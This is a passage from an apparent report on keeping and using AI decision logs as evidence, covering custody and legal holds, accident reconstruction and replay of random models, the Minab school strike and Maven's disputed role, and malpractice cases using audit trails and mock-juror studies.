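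Custodians should also practise retrieving logs. Every few months, a hospital could pick ten old cases at random, ask the vendor for the logs, and time the reply. This would reveal a broken index before anyone needed the logs for a lawsuit.

### Who should hold the log

The organisation that uses the system, the vendor and an independent body are the main candidates.

| Custodian | Advantages | Weaknesses |
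|---|---|---|
| User organisation, such as a hospital or army | Has the display state, staff actions and local settings; can stop deletion quickly | May be a defendant; may be unable to decode the vendor's files |
| Vendor | Can decode the files; its copy survives the loss of the device | May be a defendant; others depend on its searches |
| Independent body | Has no stake in the outcome | Expensive; holds a large store of sensitive data; receives only what others send |

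The snapshot in Benavides survived partly because the police had kept the car's computers, independently of Tesla, for over five years, though nobody had planned it that way. But a neutral custodian may not be able to read the data it holds. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a thumb drive and told him the data on it was corrupted. The hacker who later recovered the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access so much that he could not do it again. Tighter security protects crash data from tampering, but it also makes everyone more dependent on the manufacturer.

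Independent investigation matters even when the evidence favours the manufacturer. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The public has more reason to believe that finding from the board than from Tesla.

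With AI agents, the vendor often holds most of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers give investigators their activity logs on request. They point out that current incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Their proposal would be a clear improvement, but Benavides shows that under any system of requests, the investigator still depends on the custodian to search properly.

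Custody may also be split among more than two organisations. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that responsibility for the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. Their ten principles for managing agents include auditability and traceable identity.

For most hospitals, the best arrangement is probably to keep the full log themselves, have the vendor keep a second copy of its part, and send the fingerprints and receipts to an outside body. The outside body then needs little storage and holds no patient data. If either copy of the vendor's part disappears, the other can replace it, and the fingerprints show whether the remaining copy is genuine. Two copies without outside fingerprints would protect patients less well, because the hospital and the vendor may both be defendants and want the same entries left out. A party can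 hold a log without having the right to read all of it.

### Lost hardware and legal holds

In combat, the computer that holds the log may burn, sink or be captured. A vehicle or aircraft can send copies of its log to a base, but it may have to keep radio silence, and its link may be slow. At 2 KB per event, a decision with 12 events takes 80 seconds to send at 2.4 kbit/s, while a SHA-256 fingerprint takes about a tenth of a second to send.

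A unit with a poor link could therefore send fingerprints at once and the entries themselves when conditions allow, starting with the output, the display state and the operator's response. Anyone who later recovers the hardware can use the fingerprints to confirm that the log is unaltered. Fingerprints cannot replace a destroyed log, so the unit also needs a second recorder elsewhere or crash-resistant storage like an aircraft's.

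An enemy could also capture the recorder, but would get very little from it if its entries were protected with public-key encryption. The recorder can hold a key that only encrypts entries, while the key that decrypts them stays at the base.

Computers from civilian cars can be lost when insurers sell the wrecks for salvage and the parts are dispersed. The experts quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advise letting nobody touch the car's computer and documenting who has held its memory card, so that the data can serve as a backup to the manufacturer's copy.

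Switching a computer on can damage the evidence in its memory. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs in Benavides, said that powering up the Autopilot unit starts automatic processes, possibly including software updates, in the same memory that held the snapshot. Investigators should copy the memory before powering up the unit and work only on the copy.

Routine deletion can destroy any log before anyone sues, because legal retention periods are minimums and may run out first. A legal hold is an instruction to suspend deletion when a lawsuit or investigation is likely, but lawyers usually issue it by letter, which can be too late. In Benavides, the car marked its copy for deletion moments after the crash, before any lawyer was involved.

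A serious event should therefore trigger the hold automatically. In the missed haemorrhage case, the second CT, which revealed the bleed at 11:46, would trigger it. The hold should cover the linked log entries, both scans, the model version, the settings and that night's roster. It should go to the vendor, the archive's supplier and the hospital's IT staff, and the log should record who received it and when each confirmed that deletion had stopped. Only someone with no part in the case should be able to lift the hold.

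## Reconstructing an accident from the record

A decision log is a list of events, and investigators have to turn it into an account of what each person could have known and which failures affected the outcome. The order of their steps matters because some can spoil the evidence for others. For example, a radiologist who has looked at a reconstruction of their screen may later remember the reconstruction instead of what they saw that night.

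### The procedure

Investigators first preserve the evidence. Besides the log, they need the exact model, its settings and the display software, because vendors retire old versions and a model can't be rerun once it is gone. They should work on copies, since just opening a case in the live system adds new entries to the log.

Investigators then convert every timestamp to one clock, using the logged clock checks, and give each event a range of possible times. Where two ranges overlap, the timeline should leave the order of those events undetermined.

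To rebuild the display state, investigators load the logged items into the same version of the viewer, with the same layout, and save an image of the screen at each important moment. If the log holds a still image from the same moment, the two images should match. The operator should give their own account before seeing any of this.

The next step is to chart who knew what and when, with a row for each moment and a column for each person. Each cell should list separately the information that reached the person, the information they could have opened but did not, and the information they could not access. Someone who does not know the outcome should fill in the chart, to limit hindsight bias.

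Investigators can then replay the model by running the preserved version on the logged inputs. If the result doesn't match the logged output, they may have the wrong version or incomplete inputs, or the model's output may vary from run to run. They need to find out which before relying on further replays. Once the outputs match, they correct one input at a time and run the model again.

A replay must be isolated from the outside world. The AI agent should receive the web pages and tool results saved in the log, not current versions, and it must not be able to send real messages or order real doses of medication.

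Last, investigators test which change would have prevented the harm. A better output helps only if it reaches someone in time, that person acts on it, and the action works. If investigators estimate those chances at 90%, 80% and 70%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the change had about a 50% chance of preventing the harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). A replay can establish what the output would have been, but the three estimates depend on the timeline, similar cases and expert judgement.

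Investigators can't rerun a radiologist's original reading. The closest substitute is to mix the case in with ordinary ones and give them all to several other radiologists without telling them why. If eight out of ten miss the bleed, the original mistake looks less like carelessness. The comparison is imperfect because people in a study are usually more alert than someone reading their 38th case at two in the morning.

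### Replaying a model that samples at random

A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same input can produce different answers. Suppose the assistant that summarises patients' histories left out a blood thinner, and an investigator runs it again and gets a complete summary. The second result proves very little, because an assistant that omits the drug in 5% of runs will include it in 95% of replays.

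If an error occurs with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n replays is:

(1 − p)^n

If an error occurs in 5% of runs, 20 replays will fail to reproduce it 36% of the time, and investigators need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the error never appears in n replays, a common rule of thumb is that its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean replays therefore suggest a rate below 1%.

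Comparing two inputs also takes many runs. Suppose the drug was in an old letter and on the medication list, but the list failed to load that night. Investigators run the assistant 200 times on the letter alone and 200 times on both documents. It omits the drug in 40 runs without the list (20%) and in 6 runs with it (3%). The difference is 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the missing list clearly made an omission more likely. Ten runs of each might have produced two omissions without the list and none with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

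On these figures, loading the list would have prevented at least 85% of omissions. So the missing list probably explains the omission on the night of the accident, but no number of replays can prove it for that one run.

Some systems log the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. With the seed, investigators may be able to reproduce the original answer exactly, which is good evidence that the logged output is genuine. They would still need many runs for the comparison, because one seed gives only one sample per input. An image model like the haemorrhage tool normally returns almost the same score every time, so a few replays are enough.

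### The head CT example

The reconstructed screen for the missed haemorrhage shows the thick slices and "4%". Nothing on it indicates that the thin slices had arrived 24 seconds before the radiologist signed the report. The radiologist could have opened the scan from May and three more thick slices. The emergency doctor opened only the signed report before discharging the patient.

Suppose the tool again returns 4% on the thick slices but 31% on the thin ones, and specialists can find the bleed only on the thin ones. Investigators can then test some possible changes.

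| Change | Result | Would it have prevented the discharge? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist displays the other three thick slices | No visible bleed | No |
| Viewer announces the thin slices | Notice at 02:16:40, before the signature | Probably, if the radiologist opened them |
| Tool runs again on the thin slices | 31%, at about 02:18:33 | Only if the alert reached someone after the signature |
| Alert threshold of 3%, not 10% | Alert at 02:14:09 | Uncertain, since the thick slices would not confirm it |

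According to the log, the tool started 47 seconds after the thick slices arrived and took 66 seconds to analyse them. With the same timings, a second run on the thin slices would have finished 89 seconds after the radiologist signed. There are five times as many thin slices, and if the analysis took five times as long, the result would have come at about 02:23. Either way, it would have come before the emergency doctor opened the report at 02:31. Running the tool again would have helped this patient only if its alert could reopen a signed report or go straight to the emergency doctor.

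A vendor that simply promised to analyse the thin slices in future would therefore not have fixed the problem.

### Causing an outcome and being responsible for it

Lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act or omission. This test identifies far too many causes to settle who was responsible. The scanner's design, which sends thick slices first, counts as a cause because the radiologist would otherwise have had the thin ones. But choosing that design was reasonable, because it gets images to doctors sooner in an emergency.

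Responsibility also requires Matthias's two conditions, knowledge and control, and depends on the person's job duties. Somebody set the tool to analyse each scan only once. If they knew that better images often arrive later and had the authority to change the setting, they bear some responsibility. If the vendor never told them that the tool ignored late images, more of the responsibility lies with the vendor. Investigators cannot distinguish these two cases by replaying the model, but they might be able to from the settings history and the vendor's manual.

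The test can also clear people who did fail. Suppose nobody had set the tool to run again, and the pager that would have carried its alert had a flat battery. Correcting either fault alone would not have changed the outcome, so testing one change at a time would clear both the person who configured the tool and the person who maintained the pager. Investigators should therefore also test combinations of changes.

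### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object.

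The number of deaths varies by source. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified every person in its minimum count by name. Airwars also gives the local prosecutor's figure, which includes a six-month-old fetus and replaced an earlier total of 168. Amnesty International published a figure from its own investigation.

| Source | Deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | At least 157 | 123 |
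| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Amnesty International | 156 | Over 120 |
| Separate UN communication, July 2026 | At least 168, from information received | Not given |

*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by the CNN reporter Cohen, gives a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, attributed to Iranian state media. Other reports give 168 as the early total for children and adults together, so the higher figure may come from mistaking that total for the number of children.

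### How an outdated target record survived

The school building had once been part of the IRGC compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the compound on one site, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The American target database still listed the school as a military facility.

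An analyst had flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Others later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

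The Decoder reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the fence had already stood for about three years, so old pictures alone would not explain the error. To catch it, someone would also have had to look at the pictures and doubt the label.

Commanders may have had a reason to doubt the entry. Cohen's sources say that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to provide targets for the start of the war. This is compatible with the story of the lost note, because a warning that an entry is old is a good reason to check it but does not reveal that the building is a school.

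Specialists in preventing civilian harm could have made that check. Bloomberg reported in September that none of them assessed the site before the strike, according to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation. It linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions that had changed the team's role. The Decoder adds that target vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional, and that it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

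Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. It relied on press reports of preliminary findings, but the argument is stronger here than it would have been for the USS Vincennes, because the school was not moving and the United States chose when to start the attack, while the captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide.

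### Blaming people or blaming Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System is software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. This does not establish what the system did with this particular site.

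The early reports mostly cleared the software. On 11 March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the same case, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the IRGC compound had probably been on a list people had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would also have looked at each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

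In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. People involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

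The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The March sources mainly explained where the false label came from, while Bloomberg's sources also explained why nobody caught it. People could have created the error and software could have made it harder to notice. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search would have turned up the school. If Bloomberg is right, that argument applies only to an AI system that someone had set to look for such evidence, because Maven recommended the site based on the same wrong label that had misled the people.

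Bloomberg's sources were apparently closer to the investigation and spoke after it had run for six more months. Several of Albergotti's sources described how targeting normally works, not what happened in this case. These differences make Bloomberg's September account more credible, but still far from certain, because unnamed sources in either account may have had an interest in where the blame fell.

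Reports also differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did in its work with Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest, and Albergotti describes it as summarising documents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both Maven and Claude as "alleged" implicated systems, and the public evidence does not support a stronger claim.

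The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this was his own assessment. Overconfidence may still have played a part, since even a nominal review is a person's decision.

### Official statements and the records that would settle the dispute

Very little of this account is official. Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had not admitted causing civilian harm and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base. In July, President Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. The UN mission's findings are also official, but they are not an American admission.

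Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources or from press accounts that the Pentagon has not confirmed. Centcom or its suppliers may hold records that could test each claim.

| Claim | Basis | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The target database had the wrong label | Unnamed sources in several reports | The entry, with every edit and its date |
| An analyst flagged the school in 2019 | Los Angeles Times report, unconfirmed | The note, and a list of who opened it |
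| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Unnamed sources | Display state at approval, and any click to dismiss a warning |
| Maven recommended the site | Unnamed sources | Maven's inputs, version, output and ranking |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Unnamed sources | Time per target, files opened and rejection rate |
| Nobody reviewed the site for civilian harm | Bloomberg report, unconfirmed | Requests for review, and the replies |

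The display state may be the most important of these for judging individuals. If the warning was in the database but not on Maven's screen, the commanders who approved the target may never have seen it, and the people who designed or configured the screen would bear more of the responsibility. A commander who dismissed a warning shown on the screen had both the knowledge and the control that responsibility requires.

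A replay could then measure Maven's part in the attack. Investigators would run the preserved version on the data it had in February to check that it recommended the school, then run it again with the label corrected. The school would presumably drop off the list, but this would show only that the recommendation depended on the label. To find out whether Maven affected the choice of target, investigators would need the target list from before Maven ranked it. If Centcom already planned to strike the school on the first day, Maven had little effect on the selection. If the school was one of thousands of old entries and Maven moved it to the top, the software was a cause of the attack, even though it had not created the error.

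Overconfidence is harder to test because it concerns what people would otherwise have done. Investigators could compare how long staff spent reviewing Maven's recommendations, and how often they rejected them, with the same figures for targets from other sources. They would also have to allow for workload. A single team working for 48 hours without a break would have less than three minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The number of reviewers is not public, so the actual time per target could be much longer.

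The person who first entered the site as a naval facility was a cause of the strike, since it would not have happened without that entry, but the entry may well have been correct at the time. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note appears to have done the job properly. The managers who left the databases unconnected are harder to excuse, because The Decoder reports that Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

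### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted findings in April. Cohen's sources say Centcom then "locked down" the information from interviews with service members and let only a handful of officers see it, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake. They also say that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. One US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years. Another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

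In July, some two dozen senators demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 9 November, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, and it appears not to have published the report by early December, more than nine months after the strike.

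### A link between systems and a duty to publish

The analyst's note was accurate and was made almost seven years before the strike, but it was in a tool that the people choosing targets did not use. Better logging would therefore not have saved the school. The databases needed a link that matched entries by location, so that a note about a building would appear in the target record for the same building.

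The link would also have to do more than display a message, because commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings, if Cohen's sources are right. A safer design would suspend a target as soon as an analyst reports a possible civilian use, and keep it suspended until a named person has examined the evidence and either removed or restored the target. False reports would delay strikes on legitimate targets, and somebody would have to work through the backlog. But these drawbacks are small for a building that has stood in the same place for years, and Albergotti's military experts said that Centcom would have removed the site from its list if anyone had identified it as a school.

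The owner of a log can also decline to publish what it contains. The Pentagon released a censored version of its Vincennes investigation within two months of the shootdown, so secrecy about weapons and intelligence does not have to delay all disclosure. The senators asked only for an unclassified account of what went wrong at Minab and what the department was doing to prevent a repeat. A rule could require such an account within a fixed period, perhaps six months, and let someone outside the chain of command grant extensions for stated reasons. Under a six-month rule, the Minab account would have been due at the end of August.

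## Using the record in medical negligence cases

A patient who sues a hospital can usually ask a court to order the release of its computer records, so negligence cases are useful for studying how judges and juries use logs. The record they most often get is the audit trail of the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, orders and results. Hospitals keep audit trails mainly because privacy rules require them to. Lawyers now use the trails to test a doctor's memory, although they weren't designed for that.

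### What an audit trail holds

An audit trail lists in time order who opened a patient's record, from where, and what they did, such as viewing a page or typing, changing or printing a note. Clinicians don't normally see the trail, and hospitals don't routinely include it when they send a patient's chart to someone else. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* (Tewfik, Minzter and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what a lawyer can learn from the trail, such as whether a doctor first opened an important note hours after a colleague wrote it, or wrote their own note late and changed the time on it.

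Late entries can ruin a defence even if they are true. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which an emergency doctor sent home a patient with chest pressure, who died the next day from a blood clot in the lung. The chart said that the patient had declined an electrocardiogram and that the doctor had examined his calves. The metadata, which records when and how each entry was made, proved that the doctor had added both statements after the death. Ghaith and colleagues acknowledge that the statements may have been accurate, but the doctor settled for $3 million. They advise labelling any late addition with its date and the reason for it, which a log can easily support.

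The recorded times often need interpretation. If a doctor writes up an emergency long after it ended, the defence can argue that the doctor was busy treating the patient, and the claimant that the doctor was working out how to word it. Tewfik and colleagues also warn that vendors record different events in different detail, and that researchers have found inaccuracies in audit logs. The audit trail normally keeps some trace of a clinician overriding an alert inside the health record. But a trail that covers only the health record would contain nothing about a score shown in a separate image viewer, as in the missed haemorrhage.

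### How lawyers obtain it

American courts let each side demand relevant documents before trial, in a process called discovery. A claimant normally has to ask for the audit trail by name, and hospitals often object. Later New York judges cite Vargas v Lee, in which a man developed gangrene after foot surgery and needed an amputation. The trial court refused his request for the trail. The Journal of AHIMA explains that the court regarded it as metadata that parties do not routinely have to produce. In 2019 an appeal court reversed that decision because the trail for the period just after surgery was directly relevant to the care he had received. He later won the case, but Tewfik and colleagues say it is unclear how much the trail helped.

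In *Banker v Scherl* (2025), Judge John Kelley of the New York Supreme Court (a trial court, despite its name) wrote that a claimant must show "beyond mere conjecture" that the audit trail holds relevant information that other sources cannot supply. The claimants met this test by pointing to gaps in the chart, conflicting dates, and a report that described Mr Banker's scan as a woman's.

This test works badly for AI because the claimant has to find signs of trouble in the chart before seeing the audit trail. If the chart never mentions that an AI tool scored the scan, nothing in it looks wrong, and the claimant may not know to ask for the trail. The New York State Assembly bill *An Act to amend the civil practice law and rules* (2025), introduced in April, proposed making disclosure of audit trails compulsory in certain cases.

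A court order to produce the log may not yield a usable one. In the New York Supreme Court's *Peck v Chung* (2026), a doctor's lawyers handed over three PDF files. One was 192 pages of what looked like computer code, and according to the claimants some timestamps were missing or read "NULL". The claimants' expert alleged deliberate manipulation. The lawyers replied that a paralegal had no program that could open one of the files from the vendor, CureMD, so she had converted all three. The judge, Kelley, accepted that the defendants had nothing else to give. He ordered them to forward the original files and issued a subpoena to CureMD for the exact time of each action, who performed it, and the entries behind at least 153 updates in June 2023. The doctor had testified that she corrected only typos and dates.

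The doctor's software licence made CureMD the owner of the files the software produced, and her attempts to get the log had failed. The claimants had agreed to pay for the search. In another New York case, Miller v Sauberman, the defendants estimated that producing the metadata would cost $250,000, but the judge still ordered them to produce it. A hospital can avoid much of this expense if its purchase contract includes the right to export the complete log in a format that ordinary software can open.

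Sometimes the hospital says the trail no longer exists. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, advises asking for a signed declaration from the IT staff, getting the vendor's manual, and then questioning a representative under oath. Questioning made the difference in *Harms v Lewis*, a case in the New York Appellate Division. Representatives of two health-care organisations had stated in affidavits that the trails were no longer available, and the courts at first accepted this. When lawyers questioned them, some of their answers contradicted the affidavits and suggested that the data might still exist. In April 2026, the appeal court upheld an order for further disclosure.

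Judges also limit what a claimant can do with the software. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* reports that a court let a claimant inspect the live record at the hospital but not create a test patient in it, because discovery is for learning existing facts and a test patient would generate new ones. A judge who followed that reasoning might refuse to let a claimant rerun the hospital's AI model on corrected inputs. The claimant would then depend on the hospital or a court-appointed expert to rerun it.

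### Shaheen v Daish

Ajaz Ahmed saw his GP, Joanna Daish, on 11 February 2019 because he was increasingly breathless. She requested a chest X-ray on the computer. Under the local system, nothing happened until the patient went to the radiology department, so he had to know about the request. He never went, and he died of lung cancer in 2023. In *Amina Shaheen & Anor v Dr Joanna Daish* (2025), the High Court of Justice had to decide whether Dr Daish had told him about the request.

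Daish had no memory of the appointment and relied on her usual practice, which was to explain every such request. Before he died, Ahmed signed a statement saying that he was not told about an X-ray, but he signed it almost three years after the event, and the records contradicted it on another point. The computer entries gave the judge a timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:14 | The appointment begins |
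| 11:28 | Daish completes the X-ray request |
| 11:29 | Reception's system generates a text confirming a follow-up appointment; Ahmed has left |
| 11:32 | Daish closes her record, having added a steroid prescription |
| 11:33 | She texts Ahmed about the steroid |

The judge, Christopher Kennedy KC, found it more likely than not that she had not told him about the X-ray. She prescribed the steroid after he had gone, so it was clearly an afterthought, which made it more likely that the X-ray was too. The X-ray appeared in her record of the appointment only because the software copied it there automatically. She had typed nothing about discussing it, whereas three colleagues had noted the tests they discussed with him.

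In *How to approach evidence of a clinician's "usual practice"*, Lanchester (2026) advises lawyers to ask for all the timing data in a medical IT system, because it let the court reconstruct the consultation minute by minute. This is good advice, but the timings were only part of the case. Most of the judge's seven reasons concerned either what the notes did not record or the patient, who was worried about his health and had gone for blood tests under the same walk-in arrangement.

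The Expert Witness Institute goes too far in writing that the trail demonstrated that Daish made the request after the consultation had ended. The request came before the 11:29 text. With times rounded down to the minute, the two entries could have been anywhere from one second to almost two minutes apart, so Ahmed may or may not have been in the room at 11:28. Timestamps to the second would have narrowed this down, but could not have established what she said.

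A radiologist defending a reading from three years ago will probably also rely on their usual practice, for example by saying that they always look at the AI's score before signing. Shaheen suggests that a judge will compare that statement with what the computer recorded, and may count a missing entry against the doctor if colleagues usually made one. The ruling dealt only with preliminary issues, and the court still had to consider whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient.

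### Rulings on AI output

No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI recommendation taken from a hospital's log, though this is hard to confirm because most claims settle and many trial rulings go unreported.

The nearest precedent concerns computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. On 18 March 2004, an Ohio appeal court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit CAD results as evidence. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save*, the ruling means that a CAD analysis is not hearsay (second-hand statements that courts usually exclude) and that an expert may explain the marks to the jury. Nobody knows how much the marks influenced the jury in the Ohio case. Ridley, in *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door*, reports that the decision has authority in that part of Ohio and is persuasive in the rest of the state.

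Other courts may well admit a modern tool's output on the same reasoning, but they would then have to decide what it proves. The law professor David Simon, in Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025), thinks AI outputs are unlikely to define negligence unless a court first accepts the AI itself as the standard of care. Even without that acceptance, a logged output can show that the radiologist had a warning, and the jury can then consider whether a reasonable radiologist would have looked again.

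### Two experiments with mock jurors

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how people react to that kind of evidence. Their first experiment, which NEJM AI published in 2025, had 1,334 participants. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes them as English-speaking adults in the United States. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the story and asked only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care to the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who answered no, which counted as finding the radiologist liable.

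| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; participants learn that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; participants learn that 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share was almost 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI result than in the version without AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share fell by 6 points, but this could easily be chance, so the AI's mistake gave the radiologist no clear protection. Disclosing the error rates lowered the share by 24 points where the AI had found the bleed and by 16 where it had not.

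The benefit of disclosure was much smaller in the cancer case, at about 6 and 7 points. With roughly 136 people per version, chance alone could produce differences of less than about 10 points, so the experiment gives good evidence for this benefit only in the brain bleed case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two conditions as differing in severity.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains the effect by saying that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. This explanation fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, because a tool whose all-clears are right 99% of the time sounds close to magic. Participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by both the radiologist and such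 a reliable tool must have been hard to see.

A hospital that wants to use an error rate in its defence will have to show that the rate is right for its own patients. Suppose a tool catches 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. If 50 of every 1,000 scans contain a bleed, the tool raises 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so just over half its alarms are false. In an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 scans contain a bleed, the same tool raises 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so only 18% of its alarms are false. The vendor's published figure could therefore mislead a jury in either direction. The hospital can calculate its own figure only if its log links each output to the later diagnosis.

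The second experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), tested whether the radiologist's way of working also matters. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. Doctors then give the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage.

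In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. After the single read, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read, a difference of 22 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11. The radiologist in the second version both looked at the scan twice and formed a first opinion without the AI, so the experiment can't show which of these made participants less likely to find a breach.

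Neither experiment can predict a verdict. Participants read a short written story, with no witnesses to assess and no other jurors to argue with. They did not have to decide whether the error caused the harm or how much to award in damages. Both experiments concerned radiologists who missed something, so the results may not apply to surgeons or to false alarms that led to needless treatment. The large gaps between versions of the same story are more informative than the percentages. These findings could also affect cases that never reach a jury. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, says hospitals could use such findings when deciding whether to settle.

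### The same error with different facts preserved

Many of the facts that jurors hear come from the log. A radiologist might read a scan alone and find nothing, then see the AI's flag, look again and still find nothing. If the log starts when the AI's result appears, the jury will learn of one reading and one ignored warning, the version in which 75% of participants found a breach. If the log also has a time-stamped first opinion, the jury will learn of both readings, the version in which 53% did.

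The missed haemorrhage raises a similar problem. The tool returned 4% on the night, but 31% when investigators replayed the case on the thin slices. If only the replay is on record, a lawyer could tell the jury that the AI detects this bleed, and the case would resemble the version in which 73% found the radiologist liable. With the original output on record, it would resemble the version in which 50% did.

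The log's designers therefore influence later trials, even unintentionally. A hospital should keep the rejected flags as well as the entries that help its doctors, such as first opinions and false-alarm rates, because an injured patient needs those flags just as much. It might be tempted to leave them out. Recording a first opinion takes longer because the radiologist has to read the scan twice. Bernstein acknowledges this in AJMC (2026) and leaves each practice to weigh the extra time against the lower liability.

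### Where to keep the AI's output

Radiologists have disagreed since the days of computer-aided detection (CAD) about whether to keep the software's output in the patient's chart, in technical files or nowhere. AuntMinnie's *CAD printouts raise legal issues* reports that some mammography experts recommended putting it in the patient's record. But in Mezrich's 2013 survey of breast radiologists, most said they did not archive CAD results, and 82.2% worried that archived marks might lead to more lawsuits or greater liability.

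Their fear has some basis, because a saved mark over what turns out to be a tumour is powerful evidence for the patient. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer, argued in Diagnostic Imaging that the mark should not change the standard of care. He said an experienced radiologist who judges a marked area to be benign does not breach the standard by leaving it alone. This rule makes sense for a tool that raises many false alarms, but the mock jurors' answers suggest that laypeople may not apply it unless someone tells them how often the tool is wrong.

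Deleting the output carries risks too, and Diagnostic Imaging raised two of them when introducing a survey on CAD. A court might treat discarding the marks as spoliation (the destruction of evidence). A claimant might also run a newer version of the software on the old images and tell the jury that it finds the tumour. A hospital that had deleted the original output could not prove that the version in use at the time missed the tumour.

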